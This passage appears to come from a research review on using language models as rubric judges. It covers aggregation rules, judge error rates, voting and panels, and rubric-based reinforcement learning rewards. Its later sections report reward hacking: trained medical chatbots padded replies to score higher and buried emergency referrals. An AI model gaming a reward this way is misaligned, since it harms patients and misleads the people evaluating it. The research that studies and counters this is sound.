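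The evidence is mixed on whether judging one criterion at a time is more accurate than judging the whole checklist at once. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests judges on whether replies follow instructions, found that it was. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found no consistent advantage in 27 comparisons (three judges on nine datasets). Accuracy differed significantly in only four, with two in favour of each method. Reading the whole rubric raised Luna's and Gemini's accuracy by about six percentage points on essays by language learners, but lowered Luna's by about five points on answers to everyday questions.

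Switching methods still changed 12% to 24% of the verdicts, depending on the judge, more than rerunning the same request did. An evaluator who switches halfway through a project may therefore change the results without making them more accurate. Separate judging took 4.9 times as many requests, but cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini.

### When the criterion is unclear

Experts sometimes disagree because the grading rules do not cover a case. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 essay answers. Every grader had the question, the official grading rules, a model answer and the candidate's answer. The examiners and the models agreed closely on the ten answers to two of the questions.

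The third question was about when a company is bound by its director's actions. Three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case, and the rules do not specify how to grade that. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave average scores in or near the range of the first two examiners. Only one came close to the third examiner's scores, and none matched them consistently.

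These are scores for whole answers, but a yes/no criterion such as "explains the legal basis" would raise the same problem. Most of the models would look accurate when compared with the first two examiners, but far too lenient when compared with the third. Agreement among the models does not show who is right. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement across all 15 answers with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. α was 0.77 for three leading models and 0.36 for the examiners, but part of the reason the models agreed more is that they all interpreted the rules the same way.

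Two other studies also found more disagreement on criteria that call for interpretation. In *iOSWorld*, the judge agreed with the annotators on all 27 criteria about tapping or selecting something, but disagreed with them on 15% of those about what the agent reported. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models judge research reports, the models disagreed with each other on 28% of criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or giving enough depth.

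Clearer wording can reduce the disagreement a little. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to the criteria raised macro F1 by 0.01 to 0.03. But having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, probably because the new wording changed what the criteria meant. Someone clarifying "handles the emergency appropriately" would do better to add "for example, tells the patient to call an ambulance now" than to ask a model for a longer version.

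## Which rule copes better with a judge that makes mistakes?

Suppose a rubric has k yes/no criteria. The judge accepts an unmet criterion with probability a, rejects a met one with probability r, and makes each mistake independently of the others. If a rule requires every criterion, a flawless output passes only when the judge makes no false rejects:

P(pass, flawless output) = (1 − r)^k

An output with one unmet criterion passes only when the judge wrongly accepts that criterion and correctly accepts the rest:

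P(pass, one failure) = a(1 − r)^(k − 1)

Suppose two judges each apply a ten-criterion rubric, and an output passes only if the judge marks every criterion as met. The lenient judge has the error rates Zhu measured for Claude Haiku 4.5: it passes an unmet criterion 10.4% of the time (a = 0.104) and fails a met one 0.1% of the time (r = 0.001). It passes 99% of flawless outputs and 10% of those that fail one criterion. The noisy judge is wrong on 15% of both met and unmet criteria, about as often as strong models disagreed with a software engineer over coding criteria. It passes only 20% of flawless outputs and 3.5% of those that fail one criterion.

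The noisy judge passes fewer flawed outputs, 3.5% against 10%, because it rejects outputs at random. Dividing the second formula by the first gives a/(1 − r), which does not depend on k. With the noisy judge, an output with one failure is 0.18 times as likely to pass as a flawless one, whether the rubric has two criteria or sixty. Longer rubrics check for more faults, but they don't make a pass stronger evidence that a particular criterion was met. They also require a much more accurate judge. To pass 90% of flawless outputs, a judge can have a false-reject rate of at most 1% with 10 criteria and 0.18% with 60, the average number of criteria on Harvey's legal benchmark.

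Under an average, the noisy judge gives a flawless output an expected score of 0.85 and an output with one failure an expected score of (9 × 0.85 + 0.15)/10 = 0.78. Both scores have a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.15 × 0.85)/10 = 0.11, which is larger than the 0.07 difference between their expected values, so errors on the other nine criteria can easily hide the one real failure. If the judge scores one output of each kind, the flawless one scores higher about 55% of the time, ties 23% of the time and scores lower 22% of the time.

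This noise matters much less when an evaluator compares two systems over many outputs. If an output truly meets a share t of the criteria, its expected score is a + (1 − a − r)t, or 0.15 + 0.7t for the noisy judge. The errors shrink the expected differences between systems by 30% but don't change their order, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both. If one system meets every criterion and another always misses one, the expected gap is 0.07, which is more than four times its standard error with 100 outputs from each system.

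With the lenient judge, an output with one failure averages 0.91 and almost always clears a pass mark of 0.8. A perfect judge would give it 0.90 and also pass it, so an average can pass a severe failure no matter how accurate the judge is. A strict rule wrongly fails outputs when the judge often rejects criteria that are met.

### When mistakes cluster

Real judging errors are correlated. In Zhu's data, the number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72, compared with 0.47 if the errors had been independent. This can happen when several criteria depend on the same detail, because a judge that misreads it can get several verdicts wrong together. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding task in which a single line of settings decides several criteria. Four AI systems submitted patches that made the same effective change to that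 line and no other changes, but the judge scored three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24.

When a judge's false rejects cluster on the same outputs, fewer flawless outputs fail under a strict rule. Suppose the noisy judge is harsher on some outputs than on others, so that its false rejects on any two criteria have a correlation of 0.2. The strict rule then passes 43% of flawless outputs instead of 20%. The same correlation makes the average less reliable, because it multiplies the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 and so raises the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.19.

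For an output with one failure, the effect depends on which errors occur together. If the judge is sometimes lenient about everything, it tends to accept the unmet criterion when it also accepts all the others, which can raise the pass rate from 3.5% to as much as 15%. The pass rate falls if the judge is instead sometimes confused, because it then wrongly accepts the unmet criterion when it also wrongly rejects met ones.

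However the judge's errors are correlated, a flawless output's chance of passing lies between 1 − kr (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − r. For the lenient judge, this range is 99.0% to 99.9%, so it barely matters whether the errors are independent. For the noisy judge, the range is 0% to 85%, so an evaluator needs to measure how the errors cluster.

### Do errors multiply across a whole evaluation?

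Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, applies a similar multiplication to the stages of an evaluation. The tasks may not represent the ability being tested, simulated users may not behave like real ones, and the judge may make mistakes. Caban gives each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes that

V(total) ≤ V(tasks) × V(simulation) × V(judging)

If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 42% remains. Caban assumes that the stages fail independently and calls the inequality a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem.

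The 42% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the stages fail independently. Suppose each validity is the share of test cases that a stage leaves intact. The share that survives all three stages could then be anywhere from 25%, if each stage spoils different cases, to 70%, if the spoiled cases overlap as much as possible.

Caban warns that the true figure may be lower when one company's models generate the tasks, play the users and judge the results, because estimates from other evaluations don't account for the biases those models share. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but failures that fall on the same cases would leave more cases intact than failures spread across different ones. It is also unclear what the product of the three validities measures, because the first compares two distributions of tasks and the other two are agreement coefficients. Caban calculates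 no total for any of the five benchmark configurations surveyed, because none has a suitable measurement of the judging stage.

Caban also proposes that Krippendorff's α should be at least 0.80 when scores decide whether to deploy a model. For a criterion that half of the outputs meet, an α of 0.80 means disagreement on about 10% of verdicts. If these disagreements were all independent mistakes by the judge, a rule that requires outputs to meet all ten criteria would reject 65% of flawless outputs. The accuracy a judge needs therefore depends on the rule and the number of required criteria.

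### Fewer gates or a few permitted failures

An evaluator can make a strict rule more forgiving by requiring fewer criteria or by allowing some failures. The table compares five rules for a ten-criterion rubric that includes emergency referral, assuming each judge's errors are independent. Each cell gives the pass rate with the noisy judge, then with the lenient one.

| Criteria the judge must accept | Flawless reply | Only the referral missing | Three other criteria unmet |
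|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20% / 99% | 3.5% / 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| At least nine | 54% / 100% | 29% / 99% | 2% / 3% |
| At least eight (an average of 0.8) | 82% / 100% | 64% / 100% | 15% / 28% |
| Referral only | 85% / 100% | 15% / 10% | 85% / 100% |
| Referral and at least seven others | 73% / 100% | 13% / 10% | 14% / 28% |

With the noisy judge, allowing two failures passes 82% of flawless replies, but it also passes 64% of replies that lack only the referral. The mixed rule in the last row passes 73% of flawless replies and only 13% of those without the referral, because it tolerates errors on the other nine criteria but not on the referral, which matters most.

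The mixed rule stops working well with many gates. With six, about the number per task in sudo L7, the noisy judge would pass at most 38% of flawless outputs. If the judge's false-reject rate, r, differs between criteria, the evaluator can multiply the values of 1 − r for each gate to find how much an additional gate lowers that limit.

### Asking the same judge again

If a judge is wrong with probability e and its errors are independent, the majority of three votes is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. Voting therefore cuts a 15% error rate to about 6%. Under the rule that requires all ten criteria, this raises the pass rate for flawless outputs from 20% to 53%, while the pass rate for outputs that fail one criterion stays at about 3.5%.

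A judge tends to repeat its mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) repeatedly asked judges which of two answers was better. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, errors across repeated samples had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models.

Yang and colleagues use a beta-binomial model, in which the chance of a correct vote varies from question to question. If the correlation between votes is 0.7, a majority of three reduces a 15% error rate only to 14.5%, and the strict rule passes 21% of flawless outputs, compared with 53% if votes were independent. The model's median error in predicting the accuracy of majority votes on LLMBar was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 when they assumed independence.

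They also report that five votes raised the accuracy of their smallest judge from 46.3% to 48.2%. This is a poor test of voting because the judge was wrong more often than right, and a majority of independent votes from such a judge would be less accurate than a single vote.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) recommends repeated votes to reduce random variation and other remedies for consistent errors. Randomising the order of two answers counters a preference for whichever comes first, and testing several versions of the prompt shows how much the wording affects the verdict. In the paper's experiments, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict 25% of the time.

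### Panels of different judges

Different models share many of their errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, ρ was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. On average, each was right on 92% of the comparisons, and their majority was right on 93.3%. Three independent judges with 92% accuracy would have reached 98%.

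A panel whose judges are more independent can still be less accurate. A panel of six frontier models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time on the same comparisons.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of 1,000 items, and when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single model, and on two other datasets the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped. Kohli treated the majority label from 100 people as correct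 even when they disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable interpretations.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) also found no gain from a panel when judges compared two systems. With 25 verdicts, a majority of five judges reliably preferred the same system as people did for 18 of 23 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so for 22 when judging alone.

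If a few judges on a panel fail badly, the evaluator can pool the scores differently. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the mean with the geometric median, the set of scores with the smallest total distance from the judges' own sets. Suppose three judges should each give a reply 4 on every criterion, but the software cannot read one judge's answer and records zeros. The mean falls to 2.67, but the geometric median stays at 4. Adding judges who fail at the same rate does not fix the mean, because the share of false zeros stays the same.

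Acharya and colleagues tested this by replacing 30% of the judges' sets of scores with random extremes. On a dataset of replies that people had rated from 0 to 4, the geometric median lowered a three-judge panel's root-mean-square error from about 1.45 to 1.18. On unaltered scores, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% higher than the mean's. The mean was also slightly better when the added errors were unbiased noise.

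The test altered each judge's scores separately, so it does not cover mistakes that most of the panel shares. If two of three judges overlook the missing referral, the geometric median will usually be wrong too. With three judges and a single yes/no criterion, it is a majority vote. An evaluator can handle unreadable answers more directly by detecting them and repeating the request.

Hossain and colleagues found that the best way to pool votes depends on whether most judges share the same mistakes or only a few do. They therefore recommend using a small set of labelled examples to choose the method. On eight outside datasets, this procedure selected an ordinary majority vote every time.

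### Human review

Evaluators often have people check the outputs that fail a gate. This can correct false fails but not false passes, because nobody checks the outputs that pass. It also creates a lot of work if the judge is noisy. With ten gates, 80% of flawless outputs would go to a reviewer, compared with 15% if referral were the only gate. With the lenient judge, reviewing failures corrects very few mistakes, because nearly all of them are false passes.

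In that case, people should check the passes. Only 6 of Zhu's 180 answers actually met all ten criteria, but Haiku gave full marks to 9. A strict rule would therefore pass at least three answers wrongly, even though fewer than 5% of Haiku's verdicts were wrong.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares two judges on 62 runs from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Ten of the runs succeeded. The better judge passed 8 runs, 6 of them wrongly, and failed 8 of the 10 successes. A reviewer could catch all 6 false passes by checking the 8 passed runs, but would have to check the other 54 to find the 8 successes that the judge failed.

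People make mistakes too. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, human annotators averaged 94.5% balanced accuracy on research reports and 90.5% on coding runs, measured against the final agreed labels. The best models scored 94.7% and 89.4%.

To save money, an evaluator could have a cheap judge decide the easy verdicts and send only those it is unsure about to a second judge. This misses mistakes that the cheap judge makes confidently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this procedure with Jev or Perplexity's Decider as the first judge and LLMs as the second. The LLM judges cost at least 16 times as much but were not consistently more accurate. The procedure often cut costs by more than half, but it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points when the second stage used the LLM vendors' cheaper models.

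### Choosing a rule by its cost

To choose between rules, an evaluator also needs the share of outputs that are bad (b), the cost of a false pass (C₁) and the cost of a false fail (C₂). The expected cost per output is

b × P(pass, bad output) × C₁ + (1 − b) × P(fail, good output) × C₂

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chatbot replies, of which 900 are flawless and 100 lack only the emergency referral. If a good reply fails, a nurse has to write a new one, at a cost of 1 unit. If a reply without the referral passes, the expected harm is 20 units. With the noisy judge and independent errors, the costs are:

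| Rule | False fails | False passes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten criteria | 723 | 3.5 | 790 |
| Average of at least 0.8 | 162 | 64 | 1,440 |
| Referral and at least seven others | 243 | 13 | 500 |
| Referral only | 135 | 15 | 435 |
| Fail every reply | 900 | 0 | 900 |

Requiring only the referral gives the lowest loss here because every bad reply has the same fault. The mixed rule's loss is 65 units higher, but it would also catch most replies that fail several other criteria, though this example contains none.

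If the hospital had to choose between requiring all ten criteria and averaging them, the strict rule would be cheaper when

C₁/C₂ > (1 − b)/b × (extra share of good replies failed) / (extra share of bad replies failed)

With these figures, the right-hand side is 9 × 0.62/0.60, or about 9.3. If only 1% of replies lacked the referral, it would be about 102. The rarer the severe failure, the more harmful it has to be to justify rejecting good replies under the strict rule.

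The judge's error rates matter just as much. With the lenient judge, requiring all ten criteria would give a loss of about 215 units, compared with about 2,000 for averaging. With the noisy judge, failing every reply gives a smaller loss than any of these rules once a false pass is more than 51 times as bad as a false fail. The hospital would then need a more accurate check for the referral before it could use the judge.

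## What does a model learn when its reward is an averaged rubric?

A hospital that tests a finished chatbot with an average may accept some replies that leave out the ambulance. A developer who trains a chatbot on the same average has a bigger problem, because training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common, including replies like A if they score well.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about as many science questions. For each question, a language model wrote a rubric from a reference answer and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues then compared two rewards based on these rubrics.

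For the first reward, the judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. For the second, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the reply one overall score from 1 to 10.

One of the questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. A reply that meets every criterion except the safe dose gets 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. The instructions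 for writing the rubrics define an essential criterion as one whose omission makes the reply invalid, but under the weighted sum, omitting the safe dose lowers the score only as much as omitting both the steps of the calculation (0.7) and a remark on one of the blood readings (0.3).

The training method is GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several replies to the same question, 16 in this study, and the algorithm compares each reward with the others:

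advantage = (reward − mean reward of the set) / standard deviation of the set

Replies with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. If all the replies in a set get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

Both rewards improved the model's score on HealthBench, and the overall-score reward improved it more. The importance labels made little difference in a separate test, where the model scored 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. But HealthBench also adds up points, so a model that had learned to collect easy points could do well on it.

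Summing is still the default way to combine criteria into a reward, according to Fan and colleagues. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) note that developers of large models such as DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 also report using rubric-like criteria in training, though often without much detail.

### Easy criteria earn as much as hard ones

Let pᵢ be the probability that the model's reply meets criterion i. The expected reward under a weighted sum is

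(w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

Raising pᵢ by a given amount adds the same reward no matter how hard the criterion is or how badly the reply does on the others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this makes the easiest criteria the best targets. For example, reminding a patient to drink water may earn as much as deciding correctly whether they need emergency care, even though the model can add the reminder to almost any reply and has to reason about the symptoms to make the decision.

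The paper instead groups related criteria and gives a group's weight only to replies that meet every criterion in it. If the model meets the criteria independently, the gain from raising pᵢ is then the group's share of the total weight multiplied by the probability of meeting all the other criteria in the group.

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and the model mentions fluids in 50% of its replies and refers the patient to hospital in 10%. Under the weighted sum, raising either rate by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected reward. If the two criteria form a group that earns credit only when both are met, raising the fluids rate by 10 points adds only 0.002, because the referral is usually missing, while raising the referral rate by 10 points still adds 0.01.

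The choice to average matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation. If a model hasn't been trained on the rubric, its replies that cover the details often get the main decision right too, so an average can be a reasonable guide. But suppose a model in training writes eight replies and none contains the referral. The reply with the most extra tips gets the highest reward. Even if the tips are worth only 0.03, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the set, so this small difference determines the whole update. After hundreds of updates, replies that cover the details but miss the main decision may no longer be rare, and these are the replies on which averages and floors disagree. Qian and colleagues found that the choice of weighted sum hardly affects evaluation, but they tested it on existing replies.

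The argument is about which replies the reward favours. It does not prove that training will find them.

### A medical model that scores higher and answers worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by training two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions from the RubricHub dataset, each with a rubric of roughly 30 criteria. The models wrote eight replies to each question, and ByteDance's Doubao-mini model judged them. Training lasted 300 steps, and the main results are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

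The paper uses two measures based on HealthBench, coverage and appropriateness, each with a perfect score of 100. Coverage is the score on the benchmark's own rubric for each conversation, which resembles the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judges both. Its agreement score with physicians' verdicts on the appropriateness criteria was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

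Training on the weighted sum raised Qwen3-4B's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The same training lowered Qwen3-8B's appropriateness from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B training and saved the model every 50 steps, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50.

After training, the 4B model's replies averaged 11,700 characters, about four times as long as before. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in a long text. In another reply, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

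Two judges also compared the replies without seeing any rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model's reply in 66% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 94%.

### Putting the criteria into groups

The paper tests two forms of grouping. The simpler one keeps each criterion's wording and tells the judge that all criteria in a group must hold. The other, called ProRubric, has a language model rewrite each group as a short paragraph ending with a "failure clause", a condition that fails the group whatever else the reply contains. Both use two to five groups per question, and each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

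For example, one question is about a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns its 32 criteria into four groups: recognising the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), the tests to expect (36) and clear communication (20). The reward is still a weighted sum across the groups, so a reply that fails to recognise the emergency but passes the other three groups gets 174/233, or 0.75.

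Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's replies to 300 medical questions and measured how each edit changed the reward. The table gives the changes on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit to the reply | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
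| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

If the effects of the two edits are additive, removing a reply's key advice and naming one more item would raise its weighted-sum score by about 6 points. Anyone can run this test on a rubric before paying for the training.

Grouping removes the reward for naming items, but deleting the key advice still lowers the score very little. A likely reason is that many groups were already failing on another criterion and so earned no credit. Grouping therefore penalizes deleting the key advice only when the reply meets the other criteria in that group.

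### Changing the rule and changing other things

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with each reward. The table shows averages over three runs, except for the original model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
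| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The other alternatives to the weighted sum recovered slightly more, and all of them also raised coverage.

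Halving the length limit made replies 42% shorter but hardly helped. The shortened replies were still more than twice as long as the original model's, so this test alone does not rule out length as a cause. But the models trained with groups scored higher even though they wrote longer replies than these shortened ones. ProRubric's model also beat the weighted sum's model when both were limited to 2,048 tokens per reply, winning 83% of the medical comparisons that had a clear winner.

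The new weighting tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate criteria from the score, and penalised unnecessary tests. This didn't help either, probably because the rubrics are so long. If about four of 30 equally weighted criteria are critical, each is still less than a tenth of the total after tripling, so a reply can miss one and make up for it by meeting others.

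Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a strong penalty, the model trained on the weighted sum returned to 49.3 on appropriateness, but it had barely changed from the original and scored 28.4 on coverage. The difference between the two rewards was clearer with a weaker penalty. ProRubric then scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum scored only 27.9 and 27.7.

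Yet every model trained by reinforcement learning still scored below the original model on appropriateness. The paper attributes this partly to a trade-off, since the original model's cautious replies miss many of the criteria that coverage measures. But better coverage doesn't have to make replies less appropriate. Another model in the same study did well on both measures after learning to imitate example replies from RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. It reached 66.3 on appropriateness and matched ProRubric on HealthBench, though imitation also lowered its score on a multiple-choice medical examination by 5.7 points.

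Giving partial credit within each group worked about as well as strict conjunction, and so did a single overall score, so the results do not show that strict conjunction is the best rule. On Qwen3-8B, the overall score reached 47.6 and ProRubric reached 45.8. None of these rewards gives separate credit for each small criterion.

A single all-or-nothing group also meant that the model learned nothing from 63% to 66% of the sets of eight replies, because every reply in those sets got the same reward. That is the share to expect if each reply had about a 5% chance of passing, since 0.95⁸ is about 0.66. The final model scored as well as ProRubric's on appropriateness but 1.5 points lower on coverage.

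### Science, conversation and writing

The medical results do not fully generalize to other subjects. The researchers also trained models on science questions, general conversation and writing tasks, and scored them on four general criteria. The criteria are that a reply answers the main request first, suits the user's situation, leaves out padding and repetition, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The first two columns of figures give the change in the weighted-sum reward when the researchers edited the original model's replies, and the last two give the change in the four-criterion score after training.

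| Subject | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested detail | After training on the weighted sum | After training on ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Conversation | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, a criterion may require the reply to derive a threshold energy, so just naming the quantity earns no credit. The model can still raise its score by adding correct material that nobody asked for. Grouping the criteria in their original wording recovered at most 3.2 points in science, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so rewriting the criteria seems to matter there as well as grouping them.

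Writing improved under the weighted sum, even though adding unrequested detail raised the reward nearly as much in writing as in medicine. The editing test therefore does not predict in which subjects a model will get worse, and the paper does not explain why writing improved.

Medicine is also the only subject where both judges, working without a rubric, rated the trained model's replies worse than the original's. In conversation and writing, both preferred the trained model. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6 Luna mostly preferred the original. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges seem to have weighed those qualities differently. Extra material may help when a user wants a broad survey. On ResearchQA, which tests questions about scientific literature, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1.

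### Was the rubric incomplete?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already found that training on a weighted sum could raise rubric scores while making medical replies worse. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without getting better at what it is supposed to measure. They blame both the judge and the rubric, but not the weighted sum.

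To study how the judge affects training, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the verdicts with three frontier models. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met. On medical questions, the share of these new verdicts that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

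The stronger judge did not solve the problem. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of medical questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics included too little about what to avoid. Criteria that reward a reply for including particular content carried 90.2% of the rubric weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. As with Harvey's legal rubrics, faults are harder to list in advance than required facts. During training, the share of content-rewarding criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error-checking criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

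Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only a correlation, and they trained each version only once. They suggest adding criteria for specific faults or changing the weights next. Gunjal and colleagues had already removed the pitfalls from their rubrics, and the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They think a language model may be bad at predicting which mistakes matter, so their result does not show that well-chosen pitfalls would be useless.

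*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the plain average but repairs the rubrics. One AI agent writes a reply that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault, a second agent confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, the first rubric checks only that the reply names Paris as the capital of France, so it misses the fault in a reply that also places the capital in Asia. The agents repeat this process for up to seven rounds so that the rubric covers more such faults. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics.

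No aggregation rule could have detected the mistake about Asia, because the reply met every criterion on the list. An average, a geometric mean and a conjunctive rule would all give it full marks. But a repaired rubric can still allow compensation, because a revision only has to bring the faulty reply's score below 1. An average over 20 criteria could still give the reply 0.95.

### Telling the explanations apart

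*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents its results as evidence against the incomplete-rubric explanation, since grouping helped without any new criteria. But one of its experiments also supports that explanation. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric: the reply should answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The table shows appropriateness on Qwen3-4B.

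| Reward | Original rubric | One criterion added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Under the weighted sum, adding the new criterion helped almost as much as grouping the old ones. Doing both helped more than either alone, so the two explanations seem to describe separate parts of the problem.

The new criterion had an unusually large weight, between a sixth and a third of the total. It also requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, which is why the paper leaves it out of ProRubric. The judge applied it poorly too, marking it unmet for 54% of the original replies and for only 57% after the researchers deleted the key sentence.

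The benefit of changing the rule is also hard to isolate. ProRubric's failure clauses add requirements that were not in the rubric, and a judge giving an overall score can mark down padding even if no criterion mentions it. Both changes could therefore be filling gaps in the rubric. The runs that grouped the criteria but kept their original wording are a cleaner test, and all three beat all three runs with the weighted sum. But in those runs the judge gives one verdict per group, and it may read the criteria differently when it sees them together. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about a third of the criteria that the weak and strong judges wrongly credited had several required parts, and the reply met only some of those parts.

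The judge may also have contributed to the fall in appropriateness. All the rubric rewards in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came from Doubao-mini. A related model, Doubao-lite, was more lenient than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the difference grew with training. Doubao-lite accepted but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 27.5% of the physicians' criteria checked for the original model, and about 45% for the model trained on the weighted sum. By Doubao-lite's verdicts, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points. Training may therefore have favoured replies that this family of judges overrates. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reproduced reward hacking by building known biases into a judge.

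Researchers could learn more by sorting a trained model's bad replies by cause:

- If the rubric lists the fault and the judge notices it, but the reward is still high, the aggregation rule is to blame.
- If the reply really meets every criterion and is still bad, the rubric is incomplete.
- If the judge marks an unmet criterion as met, the judge is to blame.

A stronger judge can help identify the last kind. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks how many criteria the training judge accepts but a stronger judge rejects. Its method keeps the weighted sum but leaves out random criteria during training.

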